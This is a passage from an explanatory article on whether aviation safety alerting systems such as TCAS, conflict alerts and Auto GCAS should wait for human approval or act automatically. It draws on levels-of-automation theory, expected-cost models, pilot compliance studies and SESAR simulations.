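# Human approval before automated action in aviation safety alerting systems

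## What it means to require approval before a system acts

Aviation safety alerting systems detect dangers, such as another aircraft on a converging path or high ground ahead, and warn a pilot or air traffic controller. Many also work out a response. Some of these wait for a person to approve the response or fly the manoeuvre by hand, while others act immediately or after a short pause and let the person cancel. Engineers and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how to divide such decisions between people and machines. The best division depends largely on quantities that one can try to estimate, such as the time available, the share of alerts that are false and the harm a wrong action would do.

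Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, uses an engine failure during take-off as a test case. As an airliner accelerates along the runway, a sensor registers a failed engine and an alert comes on in the cockpit. The pilot should abort if the aircraft is still below its take-off decision speed, V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the conditions and the runway. At V1 or above, the pilot should continue, climb away and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand it, decide whether to stop and, if so, pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, because sensors fail too, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. The message "Engine failure" also means stop below V1 but continue at or above it, so the pilot has to interpret it before acting.

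This aircraft stops only if the pilot stops it. A designer could instead let a computer close the throttles by itself, but it is far from obvious whether that would be safer.

### From detection to the return of control

Six steps lead from a hazard back to normal flight: detection, alert, proposed mitigation, authorisation, action and return of control. An alert is a signal to a person that a hazard may be present. A mitigation is whatever removes or reduces the hazard (here, stopping on the runway). Authorisation is a person's decision to allow a proposed mitigation.

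In an air traffic control room, people take most of these steps. Short term conflict alert is a program that warns controllers when two aircraft are, or soon will be, closer together than the rules allow. According to guidelines from EUROCONTROL (2017), the European organisation for air navigation safety, the program processes surveillance data and can raise alerts only for aircraft whose transponders report their altitude. It gives up to two minutes' warning. The program only identifies the problem, so the controller has to devise the mitigation and radio an instruction to one or both crews. The crew then has to hear the instruction, accept it and fly it. EUROCONTROL draws this as two loosely coupled loops, one for the controller and one for the flight crew, with fixed or variable delays along the way. In effect, the mitigation needs authorisation from both the controller and the crew, who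 sit in different places and see different displays.

EUROCONTROL's reason for having the alert is that controllers attend to information selectively and can overlook a conflict. This makes any approval scheme awkward, because the person who must judge the alert is often the one who just missed the hazard, and their attention may still be occupied by the same thing.

Detection need not lead straight to an alert, either. If an engine catches fire during take-off, some airliners delay the fire bell until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after V1. The designers of those aircraft judged that sounding the bell immediately would do more harm than delaying it.

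After an automatic manoeuvre, someone has to take back control of the aircraft, whereas a pilot who flies the mitigation by hand never gives it up. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, lists an unexpected transfer of control to the human among the "automation surprises" that designers should plan for. People also need to know what the machine is doing while it acts. The National Academies' *Mitigation and Implementation*, a chapter on future American systems that would find and reduce risks during flights, states that even when a system has authority to act alone, operators may need to know about the risk and the response so that they can let the response continue or override it.

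### Consent, veto and manual execution

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's human factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a person used to carry out. On that definition a function seems to be either automated or not. The usual way of filling in the middle comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how operators and computers could share the control of remote vehicles, and their scale of levels of automation has since spread to aviation and many other fields. In the simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992, it runs as follows:

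1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then carries out its suggestion.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
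8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

At level 5, action by consent, the system acts only after a person approves. At level 6, action unless vetoed, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it, sometimes within a set time. The two can look almost identical to an attentive operator, who may see the same proposal and can get the same result at either level, but they differ when the operator does nothing. A pilot who is busy, confused or unconscious blocks the mitigation at level 5 and permits it at level 6. A designer choosing between these levels is therefore choosing which error the operator's silence can cause, an unaddressed hazard at level 5 or an unnecessary manoeuvre at level 6. Inagaki places Auto GCAS, a system that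 flies a combat aircraft away from the ground if the pilot does not respond to a warning, at level 6.

Many aviation researchers hold that a human operator must always keep the final authority, a principle they call human-centred automation. Level 6 already violates this principle. ICAO similarly argues that as long as people are responsible for a task, they need the authority to exercise that responsibility and the controls to intervene. This is a good argument for giving them a working override and enough information to use it, but a weaker one for requiring their consent, because a veto also lets them intervene if they have time to use it.

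The main argument against requiring approval, which Inagaki quotes from the engineer William Rouse, is that people need an automatic aid most when they have the least attention to spare for managing it. A person with enough capacity to instruct and supervise the aid could probably have done the task alone. The laboratory evidence that Inagaki reviews is mixed. Harris and colleagues found in 1994 that when workload rose abruptly or unexpectedly, automation might help less if people had to switch it on themselves than if the computer did so. A year earlier they had found that tired participants were less likely to engage automation even when they were supposed to. But Hilburn and colleagues compared a design that needed human approval with one that did not and found a slight disadvantage when the computer took the initiative. Participants in such experiments typically do several tasks at once,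 such as tracking a target and managing resources, so the results are better evidence of how busy people hand over routine work than of how they answer a single urgent alert.

In the most common arrangement in airliners, the pilot must carry out the mitigation personally, which is neither consent nor veto. The collision avoidance system TCAS can issue an instruction to climb but cannot start the climb, and the ground proximity warning system (GPWS), which warns of terrain, has the same limit. The pilot agrees to the manoeuvre by flying it. As with consent, no mitigation happens if the pilot does not respond, but manual execution adds another way to fail, because a pilot can agree to the right response at once and still perform it badly.

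In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, began a terrain escape manoeuvre as soon as the ground proximity warning sounded. They had extended the speed brake, which adds drag, earlier, while they still intended to descend, and they did not retract it. The aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that automatically stowing the speed brake at maximum thrust could have saved the flight, and that this would hardly have overruled the pilots, since no pilot is likely to want full thrust and the speed brake together. It would have helped carry out the escape manoeuvre they had already chosen.

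Cali also suggests that a single level of automation is too coarse to describe a whole system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers should choose a level separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A terrain warning system can thus be highly automatic in gathering and analysing data while leaving the flying entirely to the crew. A committee of the US National Research Council applied this approach to future air traffic control. Sheridan later recalled that, after much debate, the committee concluded that computers could and should do most of the acquisition and analysis, and that human controllers should make the decisions, apart from certain decision aids then under development. In this scheme, approval comes after a decision is selected and before it is implemented.

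### The time budget

Every arrangement has to satisfy the same constraint:

t(detection) + t(decision) + t(authorisation) + t(execution) ≤ T

T is the time from when the hazard becomes detectable to the last moment at which the mitigation still works. Detection uses up part of T before anybody hears an alert. The time left after the alert is the time budget, which must cover the decision, the authorisation and the execution. Execution includes the aircraft's response, which can be slow.

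Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is 60 seconds. Detection takes 15 seconds, which leaves a time budget of 45. Working out a suitable turn takes 10 seconds, the controller's approval takes another 10, and the radio call, the crew's reaction and the turn together take 20. The total is 55 seconds, so the mitigation works with 5 seconds to spare. If the controller is in the middle of another call and needs 20 seconds to approve, the total is 65 seconds and the mitigation comes too late, even though nobody made a mistake.

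In this sum, t(authorisation) has no upper limit when the system needs consent, because it lasts however long the person takes to respond. Even if a designer has measured the average, some responses may take much longer. With a veto, the designer sets the length of the window, and t(authorisation) cannot exceed it. However, a short window may expire before the person has understood the alert, which leaves them with little real control.

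Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared these options in a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant, in which operators must shut off the coolant flow in a particular pipe. They simulated levels 5, 6 and 7, varying the assumed reliability of the humans and the automation. Level 6, which allows a veto, gave the shortest expected time to complete the procedure. Level 7, which acts first and informs the operator afterwards, gave the lowest mental workload. Level 5, which requires approval, was best on neither measure. However, the simulation measured speed and workload, while approval is required mainly to prevent wrong actions.

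Some designers require human approval only when there is time for it. Aegis, a warship's air defence system, has a mode in which weapon delivery is automatic except that an operator must press the fire button. In another mode, the ship defends itself without an operator, for attacks that leave too little time for a person to complete the required actions.

A larger T would ease the problem, and sometimes earlier detection matters more than who authorises the action. On 6 July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214 struck a sea wall while landing at San Francisco. The airline required a stabilised approach by 500 feet, but the crew continued below that height without one. They began a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) only at 100 feet and could not complete it before the impact. The National Academies chapter suggests that a future safety system could have recognised the problem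 and, depending on its authority, either advised the crew to go around or started the go-around itself while the aircraft was still at a safe altitude. Advice might have been enough at 500 feet, but by 100 feet even an automatic go-around would presumably have failed, since the crew's own attempt did.

Earlier warnings rest on less certain predictions, though. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for modernising air traffic management, says the central difficulty in building conflict alerts is keeping false alerts to a minimum while making sure that every real conflict triggers a warning in time. The difficulty is greatest near airports, where aircraft fly closer together and turn more often.

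### Why an accurate detector gives many false alerts

A false alert warns of a hazard that does not exist. When a hazard is rare, a detector that is right 99% of the time gives alerts that are right far less often than that.

If a detector examines 100,000 situations, of which 10 are hazardous, and recognises 99% of the hazardous ones, it raises about 10 true alerts. If it also misjudges 1% of the 99,990 safe situations, it raises about 1,000 false alerts. The person who receives these alerts will find that about one in a hundred describes a real danger, even though the detector has not malfunctioned.

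The general formula is Bayes' rule. If h is the share of situations that are hazardous, s the share of hazards that the detector catches and f the share of safe situations in which it raises an alert anyway, then the chance p that a given alert is true is

p = h·s / [h·s + (1 − h)·f]

When h is tiny, p depends mostly on f. In this example, if the detector misjudged only 4 safe situations in every 10,000 instead of 100, a 25-fold improvement, p would rise to about 0.2, and four alerts in five would still be false.

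Nuisance alerts add to the operator's load. They are correct by the system's rules, but the operator finds them unnecessary or too early, for example when the controller has already given the instruction that will resolve the conflict. According to EUROCONTROL, conflict alerts are useful only if nuisance alerts stay below a locally acceptable threshold and the warning leaves enough time to resolve the situation.

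### When approval pays

The best reason to require approval is that a person may recognise and reject false alerts, while the best reasons not to are delay and the risk of rejecting genuine ones. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, showed how to weigh such considerations using expected values. Their criterion uses the probabilities of misses and false alarms for the human and for the automation, the losses from wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. A similar but simpler rule covers approval, as an illustrative model that does not describe any particular aircraft.

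Let p be the probability that an alert is true, F the loss from mitigating a false alert, and M the loss from leaving a true one unmitigated. The approver rejects a share r of false alerts and a share w of true ones. When the approver accepts a true alert, the delay removes a share d of the protection. Assume that automatic action would protect fully against a true hazard, and that mitigation causes no loss when the hazard is real.

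Automatic action then costs money or safety only on false alerts. Its expected cost per alert is

(1 − p)·F

With approval, the false alerts that slip past the person still cost F each, which contributes (1 − p)·(1 − r)·F. Among true alerts, a share w goes unmitigated at the full cost M, and the remaining share 1 − w loses d·M through delay. The expected cost per alert is therefore

(1 − p)·(1 − r)·F + p·[w + (1 − w)·d]·M

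Approval is the better choice when this second sum is smaller than the first. Subtracting (1 − p)·(1 − r)·F from both sides leaves the rule:

(1 − p)·r·F > p·[w + (1 − w)·d]·M

The left side is what the person saves by stopping unnecessary mitigations, and the right side is what the person loses by blocking or delaying necessary ones.

An approver with r = 0.8 and w = 0.05 is rather good, catching four false alerts in five and wrongly rejecting only one true alert in twenty. With p = 0.2, d = 0.02 and M = 100, the right-hand side is 0.2 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) × 100 = 1.38. If an unnecessary mitigation does little harm, with F = 1, the left-hand side is 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64, which is less than 1.38. The system should therefore act automatically, even though four out of five of its actions will be unnecessary. If an unnecessary mitigation does five times as much harm, the left-hand side rises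 to 3.2 and the system should require approval. Approval becomes the better choice when F exceeds about 2.2.

Other inputs can also change whether approval is worthwhile. With F = 1, approval becomes worthwhile once p falls below roughly 0.10, so the detector in the earlier example, with one true alert in a hundred, would need a human check even at this low value of F. With F = 5, approval stops being worthwhile once delay destroys about 12% of the protection, so a tight time budget can outweigh a large number of false alerts.

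The same calculation applies to a veto, with different values for the person's performance. Because the mitigation now proceeds unless the person objects, fewer true alerts go unanswered, but more false ones lead to action. If r drops to 0.5 and w to 0.01 while d stays at 0.02, the veto has a lower expected loss than either consent or fully automatic action for values of F between about 1.5 and 3.3. The calculation also applies to manual execution if w includes the cases in which the person agrees but fails to carry out the manoeuvre.

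The model's weakest point is that it treats r and w as fixed properties of a person. They probably move together, because somebody who becomes more willing to dismiss alerts will dismiss more true ones as well as more false ones. They also depend on p, since a long run of false alerts leads people to expect another, and on how far people trust the machine's proposals. Experiments on automation bias (the tendency to accept a proposal without checking it) have tried to measure that trust. F is also hard to estimate, because an unneeded climb may only waste some fuel and spill a few drinks, or it may put the aircraft in the path of another one. The model also favors automation by assuming that automatic action protects fully.

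Inagaki did this calculation more carefully for an engine failure on take-off, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate. He proved within his model that neither the pilot nor the computer should always hold the authority. The pilot should decide at speeds far below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if there is a chance that the pilot will hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, the choice depends on the situation. Keeping the pilot in charge throughout would require at least a different display, one that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" so that the pilot doesn't have to work out which action the failure calls for. When Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested the idea in experiments, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between person and computer.

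## Mid-air collision warnings that the pilot must carry out

Airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, for the rare occasions when air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. The version in general use, TCAS II, works out a complete avoidance maneuver, such as a climb, a descent or a level-off, and instructs the crew to fly it. On most aircraft, the maneuver happens only if the pilot carries it out. Few other safety systems that depend on a human response have such good records. Transponders report the instructions to radar stations on the ground, so analysts can compare each one with what the aircraft did next.

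### From traffic advisory to resolution advisory

TCAS II tracks nearby aircraft through their transponder signals. It works independently of air traffic control and takes no account of clearances or what either crew intends, according to *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), a guide that IATA, the airlines' trade association, wrote with EUROCONTROL. When another aircraft might become a threat, a voice in the cockpit announces "Traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory (TA) helps the crew look for the other aircraft and prepares them for an instruction, but they are not supposed to manoeuvre yet.

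If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), usually 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. An RA gives a range of vertical speeds, which many cockpits show as a green band on the vertical speed indicator. RAs never include turns. TCAS reassesses the RA every second and may strengthen it, weaken it or reverse it if the other aircraft moves unexpectedly. When the conflict is over, TCAS announces "Clear of conflict", and the crew return to their assigned altitude.

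When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one crew receives an RA to climb and the other an RA to descend. A wrong response is therefore worse than no response, because a pilot who descends against an RA to climb is moving the same way as the other aircraft, as happened in the 2002 collision at Überlingen. Under IATA's guidance, pilots must never manoeuvre against an RA and must follow it even if a controller has told them to do something else. Once the crew report an RA, the controller should stop trying to alter their flight path, and is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others until the crew report that they are clear. Acting on an RA requires only the crew's agreement, while acting on a conflict alert in a control room requires the controller's as well.

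The standard assumption in the design of TCAS is that the pilot starts to respond to a resolution advisory (RA) within 5 seconds and accelerates vertically at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, until the aircraft reaches the required rate, normally 1,500 feet per minute. If the RA later changes, the pilot has 2.5 seconds to respond, and should use 0.35 g if the RA reverses direction or calls for a faster climb or descent.

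These numbers determine how much height a pilot can gain. Suppose a level aircraft receives an RA to climb t seconds before the closest approach and the pilot starts to respond after D seconds. If v is the required climb rate and a the acceleration, the height gained is

h = v·(t − D) − v²/(2a)

Here v is 25 feet per second and a is about 8 feet per second squared, so the last term is about 39 feet. With t = 20 and D = 5, the aircraft climbs about 336 feet. If the other aircraft descends by the same amount, they gain about 670 feet of separation. Each second of delay reduces the climb by 25 feet, so a pilot who takes 10 seconds to start gains only 211 feet. A pilot who never responds gains none of the 336 feet.

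### How pilots respond

Resolution advisories (RAs) are so rare that many pilots will go years between them. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2021) reports about one for every 6,600 flight hours, based on a EUROCONTROL study of twelve months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. The revised edition, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), examined 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least 8 seconds. It excluded shorter ones because the pilot might not have had time to respond.

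EUROCONTROL scored the responses in two ways. Method A checks only whether the aircraft's vertical speed is within a margin of the required rate at a fixed moment after the RA. Method B allows for the aircraft's vertical speed when the RA began, the 5-second reaction time and the limit on acceleration, so a pilot who is on the way to the required rate gets credit. The results at 8 and 12 seconds were as follows.

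| Method and time after the RA | Followed | Too weak or no response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, 8 seconds | 38% | 24% | 34% | 5% |
| Method A, 12 seconds | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Method B, 8 seconds | 55% | 40% | 1% | 4% |
| Method B, 12 seconds | 54% | 34% | 1% | 11% |

The 12-second rows cover only RAs that were still active at 12 seconds. The percentages also exclude 144 of the 1,176 RAs, which only told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds, because the radar messages lacked the detail needed to score them. Method B's 8-second figures cover 894 RAs because its overall table omits some of the shorter level-offs. With those added back from the study's other tables, pilots followed 561 of 1,029 RAs, which is still 55%.

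Method A classed the responses to 34% of RAs as opposite, but most of these pilots probably did not fly the wrong way. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the international federations of controllers and pilots, repeated the figure as the share of crews who had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Nearly all of these cases were RAs to level off, and Michalski and Drozdowski found that most were late responses by aircraft with high vertical speeds. Even a perfect response can fail Method A. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the RA begins, and the pilot waits exactly 5 seconds and then pushes over at 0.25 g, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute at the eighth second. Many of the real responses were much slower than that, and in one example the crew complied more than 20 seconds after the RA. Method B, which counts a response as opposite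 only if the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction, puts the share at 1%.

RAs to level off made up 65% of the total, and many of them are nuisance alerts. A typical one occurs when an aircraft climbs quickly towards its assigned altitude while another flies level 1,000 feet above that altitude. The crew know they are about to level off, but TCAS projects the climb past the assigned altitude and predicts a collision. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often delay their response until they reach their assigned altitude. If so, they are doing what a human check is meant to do, which is to judge the alert using information that TCAS lacks. They are also taking a risk, because the same RA would appear if they or the other crew had misheard a clearance.

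Pilots complied much less often with RAs to climb or descend than with RAs to level off. At 8 seconds, by Method B, they were properly following 30% of RAs to climb and 34% of RAs to descend, compared with 69% and 62% for the two kinds of level-off. Of the 270 RAs to climb or descend, 63 (23%) had produced no measurable response by then. More time did not help much. Of the 35 crews who had not responded to an RA to climb at 8 seconds, 20 had still not responded at 12 seconds, 2 had begun to move the wrong way, and the RA had ended for the other 13.

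Airline crews followed resolution advisories (RAs) more often than most other crews. By Method B at 8 seconds, they followed 59% of RAs, compared with 40% for business aircraft crews. Business aircraft crews gave no response to 16% of RAs, compared with 6% for airline crews.

It is harder to show that poor responses led to closer encounters. When aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally, the vertical gap after a resolution advisory (RA) to descend averaged 393 feet if the pilot followed it (only five cases) and 250 feet if the pilot did not respond (only nine). RAs to level off showed no consistent pattern, probably because most of those aircraft would have levelled off in time anyway.

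The radar study did not examine why pilots fail to comply, but EUROCONTROL and IATA had earlier surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries on that question. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, pilots did not follow 15% of RAs and flew 6% in the opposite direction. The most common reason, at 45%, was that they could see the other aircraft. This could plausibly explain why pilots deliberately ignore RAs at low altitude, where aircraft are slower and easier to spot. It explains less of what the radar recorded, because crews also failed to follow RAs properly at high altitude, and a pilot who responds too gently has presumably not decided to refuse. The survey probably captured decisions that pilots remembered making, while the radar data also included slow or gentle responses that they may never have noticed.

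### Why missing responses cost more than slow ones

In 2011 the SESAR partnership tested whether having the autopilot fly RAs would be safer on every type of aircraft that carries TCAS. SESAR JU's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* describes simulations built on a statistical model of European air traffic encounters. The main result is a risk ratio, the risk of collision with TCAS divided by the risk without it.

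In the reference case, pilots fly by hand and 20% of them do not respond. That share is an average of 30% below about 5,000 feet and 10% above. The rest respond exactly as the TCAS standard expects. The risk ratio is then 32.3%, so TCAS removes about two-thirds of the risk. (IATA estimates a fivefold reduction, which would be a ratio of 20%, so the simulation is the gloomier of the two.)

The analysts then gave every aircraft an autopilot that could fly RAs, and varied how long it took to start. In one set of runs the same 20% of crews prevented the automatic response. In the other, the aircraft flew every RA. With an acceleration of 0.25 g, the risk ratios were:

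| Delay before the autopilot responds | 20% of crews still do not follow RAs | Every RA flown |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| 5 seconds | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| 4 seconds | 30.9% | 12.5% |
| 3 seconds | 30.3% | 11.6% |

An autopilot that always responds after 7 seconds is safer than one that responds after 3 seconds but is switched off by a fifth of crews. The 7-second figure in the right-hand column is well below the 3-second figure in the middle column. Removing the non-responders lowers the ratio by 15.7 to 18.7 points, depending on the delay, while cutting the delay from 7 seconds to 3 without removing them lowers it by 8.3 points.

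The formula for height gained suggests that this is because a pilot who starts two seconds late loses only 50 feet out of several hundred, which often still leaves a safe gap, while a pilot who does not respond gains no height. In the decision rule from the previous section, the share of true alerts that go unanswered (w) therefore matters far more here than the protection lost to delay (d). With a 5-second delay, TCAS removes 84.5% of the risk if every aircraft responds and 67.0% if a fifth do not, a loss of about a fifth of the protection. Slowing the autopilot's response from 3 seconds to 5 loses only about 4%.

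Imprecise flying had even less effect. When the analysts replaced the perfect manual pilots in the reference case with pilots whose delays and accelerations varied as they do in real operations, the ratio rose only from 32.3% to 33.2%.

In the table, an autopilot with a 5-second delay does slightly worse than the manual reference (33.0% against 32.3%), although both start after 5 seconds and have the same share of non-responders. This is because the simulated autopilot also took 5 seconds to respond to later changes in the RA, while the standard pilot takes only 2.5 seconds. The analysts recommended a delay of 4 seconds or less.

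The right-hand column is a best case because it assumes that no crew intervenes. The 20% in the middle column is also an assumption, though the later radar study partly supports it. By Method B, only 9% of crews overall gave no response at 8 seconds, but the figure was 23% for RAs to climb or descend, where a missing response matters most.

In a further simulation, SESAR had the autopilot respond after 2 seconds and used the time saved to delay the TCAS RA by 3 seconds. Some aircraft that were about to level off 1,000 feet apart then received no RA, which would remove a well-known annoyance for pilots and controllers. Safety still improved by about 60% over the manual reference. In one simulated encounter, however, the earlier RA had kept the aircraft 1,200 feet apart, but the later RA sent one across the other's path just as the other began to climb, and they passed 50 feet apart. The analysts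 judged that geometry to be rare.

### Airbus's automatic response

Airbus had already built such a system, an autopilot/flight director mode called AP/FD TCAS, which it describes in *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*. A TA arms the mode and an RA engages it. If the autopilot is on, it flies the aircraft to a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the green band, so the crew can clearly see that the aircraft is complying. If the pilot prefers to fly by hand, the flight director (guidance bars on the main display) shows what to do. When the conflict is over, the aircraft heads back towards its selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute.

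The automatic system follows a resolution advisory (RA) unless the crew vetoes it. The crew can take over at any time, but SESAR JU's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, the requirements that followed the simulations, notes that refusing an RA now takes a deliberate action.

The requirements also forbid any switch that would let crews block the automatic response in advance while leaving RAs on. Crews who do not want to follow RAs must select TA-only mode instead, because avoidance manoeuvres are coordinated between aircraft. If a crew leave RAs on and then ignore one, the other aircraft may be making a manoeuvre that depends on theirs. In TA-only mode, the other aircraft's TCAS can take account from the start of the fact that they will not follow RAs. According to SESAR, both simulations and operational monitoring show that this is safer than leaving RAs on and ignoring them.

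Crews seem content to let the autopilot fly RAs. In an Airbus analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of RAs. The sample of RAs was probably small, though. In IATA's data from airlines, the altitude band with the most RAs had 0.18 per 1,000 flights, and at a similar rate 130,000 flights would produce only a few dozen. The remaining 9% were not necessarily all refusals, because some of those crews may have flown the RA by hand.

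Adoption has been slow on older aircraft. According to figures Airbus published in or shortly before 2022, the mode was active on just over 30% of its A320-family and A330 aircraft in service, although it had been standard on new A330s since 2012 and on new A320s since 2017. Some of the others already had the equipment, and their airlines only had to activate it. Airbus also makes a function that reduces the number of RAs. If a TA occurs as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude, the autopilot slows the climb or descent before an RA to level off becomes necessary.

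Pilots' representatives did not oppose automatic responses in principle, but they set conditions. In IFALPA's *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014), the international federation of airline pilots listed seven requirements:

1. The system should work through the flight director, so that pilots can either couple it to the autopilot or fly the guidance by hand.
2. It should be able to fly every kind of RA, with manoeuvres large enough to resolve the conflict but gentle enough not to injure people in the cabin, and it should not operate below 1,500 feet above the ground.
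3. Pilots should be able to disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre.
4. A warning should precede any automatic change of flight path.
5. The system should be able to guide the aircraft back to its cleared path afterwards.
6. The displays should show clearly that the manoeuvre will avoid the other aircraft.
7. The system should fit in with other critical warnings, so that the most urgent one takes priority.

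The Airbus design meets several of these conditions. The TA normally provides the warning, and the crew can disconnect the autopilot at any time. The sixth condition is harder to meet. A needle in the green band shows that the aircraft is complying with the RA, but pilots would need more information to judge for themselves whether the RA will work. Without it, they can veto the manoeuvre but have little basis for deciding when they should.

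### The case for letting pilots refuse

Pilots can sometimes see that an RA is unnecessary. In clear weather, a crew may watch the other aircraft pass safely below and see no reason to disturb a stable approach. But they may be watching the wrong aircraft, and IATA warns crews not to assume that the traffic they can see, or the traffic on their display, triggered the RA. It is also hard to judge by eye, in a few seconds, whether a distant aircraft is slightly above or below.

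An incident near Sudbury, Ontario, in October 2016 shows the risk of procedures that let pilots decide whether to follow an RA. Two Dash 8 turboprops were converging at about 4,000 feet when both crews received RAs. One captain was instructed to maintain vertical speed but manoeuvred against the RA, as the airline's procedures allowed. This reduced the vertical separation until the aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.4 nautical miles apart. The captain had probably never practised that kind of RA, because the simulator training covered only climbs, descents and their reversals.

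A better argument is that an aircraft cannot always do what an RA requires. At high altitude a heavy airliner may be unable to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and near the ground or close to a stall the manoeuvre itself could be dangerous. IATA tells crews to put stall, wind shear and terrain warnings ahead of an RA. But a computer can apply the same priorities, and SESAR's requirements provide for an RA to end when one of those warnings occurs. If the only problem is a weak climb, a partial response is usually worth making. In one SESAR simulation, two aircraft were climbing towards each other and the lower one did not follow its RAs. They passed 560 feet apart when the upper aircraft climbed at the full rate, 335 feet apart when it could manage only 1,000 feet per minute, and with no separation when the analysts set TCAS not to issue RAs to climb.

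The strongest argument for a human check is that an autopilot would follow a false RA just as it would a real one. On 1 March 2025 several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received TCAS alerts about aircraft that did not exist, and some abandoned their approaches. Senator Ted Cruz said at a hearing later that month that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone equipment in a radio band similar to the one TCAS uses, despite a warning from the FAA. False alerts could also be caused deliberately. In January 2025 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, warned that someone with the right radio equipment could make nonexistent aircraft appear on TCAS displays and possibly trigger RAs, although it thought this unlikely outside a laboratory.

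It is not clear how much the right to refuse helps in such cases. A false RA looks and sounds like a real one, and the crew have 5 seconds to respond. They can look outside, but seeing nothing proves little at night or in cloud, and a controller's reply will probably come too late. Most crews should therefore follow a false RA, as some did at Washington, even if it means an unneeded climb or another approach. The right to refuse is more useful after the first few false alerts, when controllers can warn following crews that TCAS is unreliable in that area. Those crews have time to decide whether to select TA-only mode before an RA occurs. Approval therefore works better here when crews decide whether to trust TCAS for the next ten minutes than when they judge each RA.

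### ACAS X and the gap near the ground

Most airliners still use TCAS II in 2026. Its intended successor is ACAS Xa, the version of the newer ACAS X family meant for large aircraft. The FAA has funded work on ACAS X since 2008, and the standards for ACAS Xa date from 2018.

TCAS II selects RAs by applying fixed rules, while the new system, ACAS X, uses a large table of actions calculated in advance. To build the table, engineers start from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assign penalties to bad outcomes, such as a near-collision, an unnecessary alert or a reversed RA. They then use dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions under uncertainty, to calculate the best action in every situation. In flight, the system estimates about once a second where each aircraft probably is and how fast it is moving, and looks up the best action, which may be to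 do nothing. This resembles the comparison in the previous section, repeated for an enormous number of cases. The designers expect fewer unnecessary alerts as well as better safety.

The pilot's role, however, is the same with ACAS Xa. It uses the same displays and RAs as TCAS II, and IATA's guide applies the same standards to pilots' responses. If the new system produces fewer nuisance alerts, pilots may take the alerts they do get more seriously, but nothing in the design ensures that an RA is followed. That would require a link to the autopilot like the one Airbus has built.

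TCAS II stops issuing RAs when a descending aircraft is less than about 900 feet above the ground, so neither a quick pilot nor an automatic response can help then. Aircraft fly close together near airports, so RAs there would often be unwanted, and there is little room to descend. The pilots' federation wanted automatic responses to stop higher, at 1,500 feet, to prevent nuisance activations during take-off and landing.

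On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National collided with an army helicopter about 300 feet above the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the jet's crew had received a traffic advisory (TA) about 19 seconds earlier. No resolution advisory (RA) followed, because the jet was already too low. Nineteen seconds is within the range that RAs normally allow, so lack of time alone did not rule out an escape. The TA warned the crew without proposing a maneuver, while they were busy landing at night. They pulled the nose up only about a second before impact.

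The helicopter's crew had told the controller that they had the jet in sight, and the controller had left them to stay clear of it. In its final findings in January 2026, the NTSB mainly blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to the approach path, and the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to keep apart by sight.

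## Ground avoidance and emergency landing without a reply from the pilot

Like a resolution advisory (RA), a terrain warning in a fighter cockpit has no effect unless the pilot flies the escape. Pilots who had such warnings kept crashing undamaged aircraft into the ground, an accident called controlled flight into terrain. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the US Air Force had 34 of these accidents with F-16s between 1992 and 2004, in which 24 people died. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain.

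False alarms made pilots trust the warnings less. Pilots could also misread a true warning, or understand it and fly the escape maneuver badly. Better warnings could not help pilots who are unconscious or no longer know which way is up, a problem that Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point to in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*.

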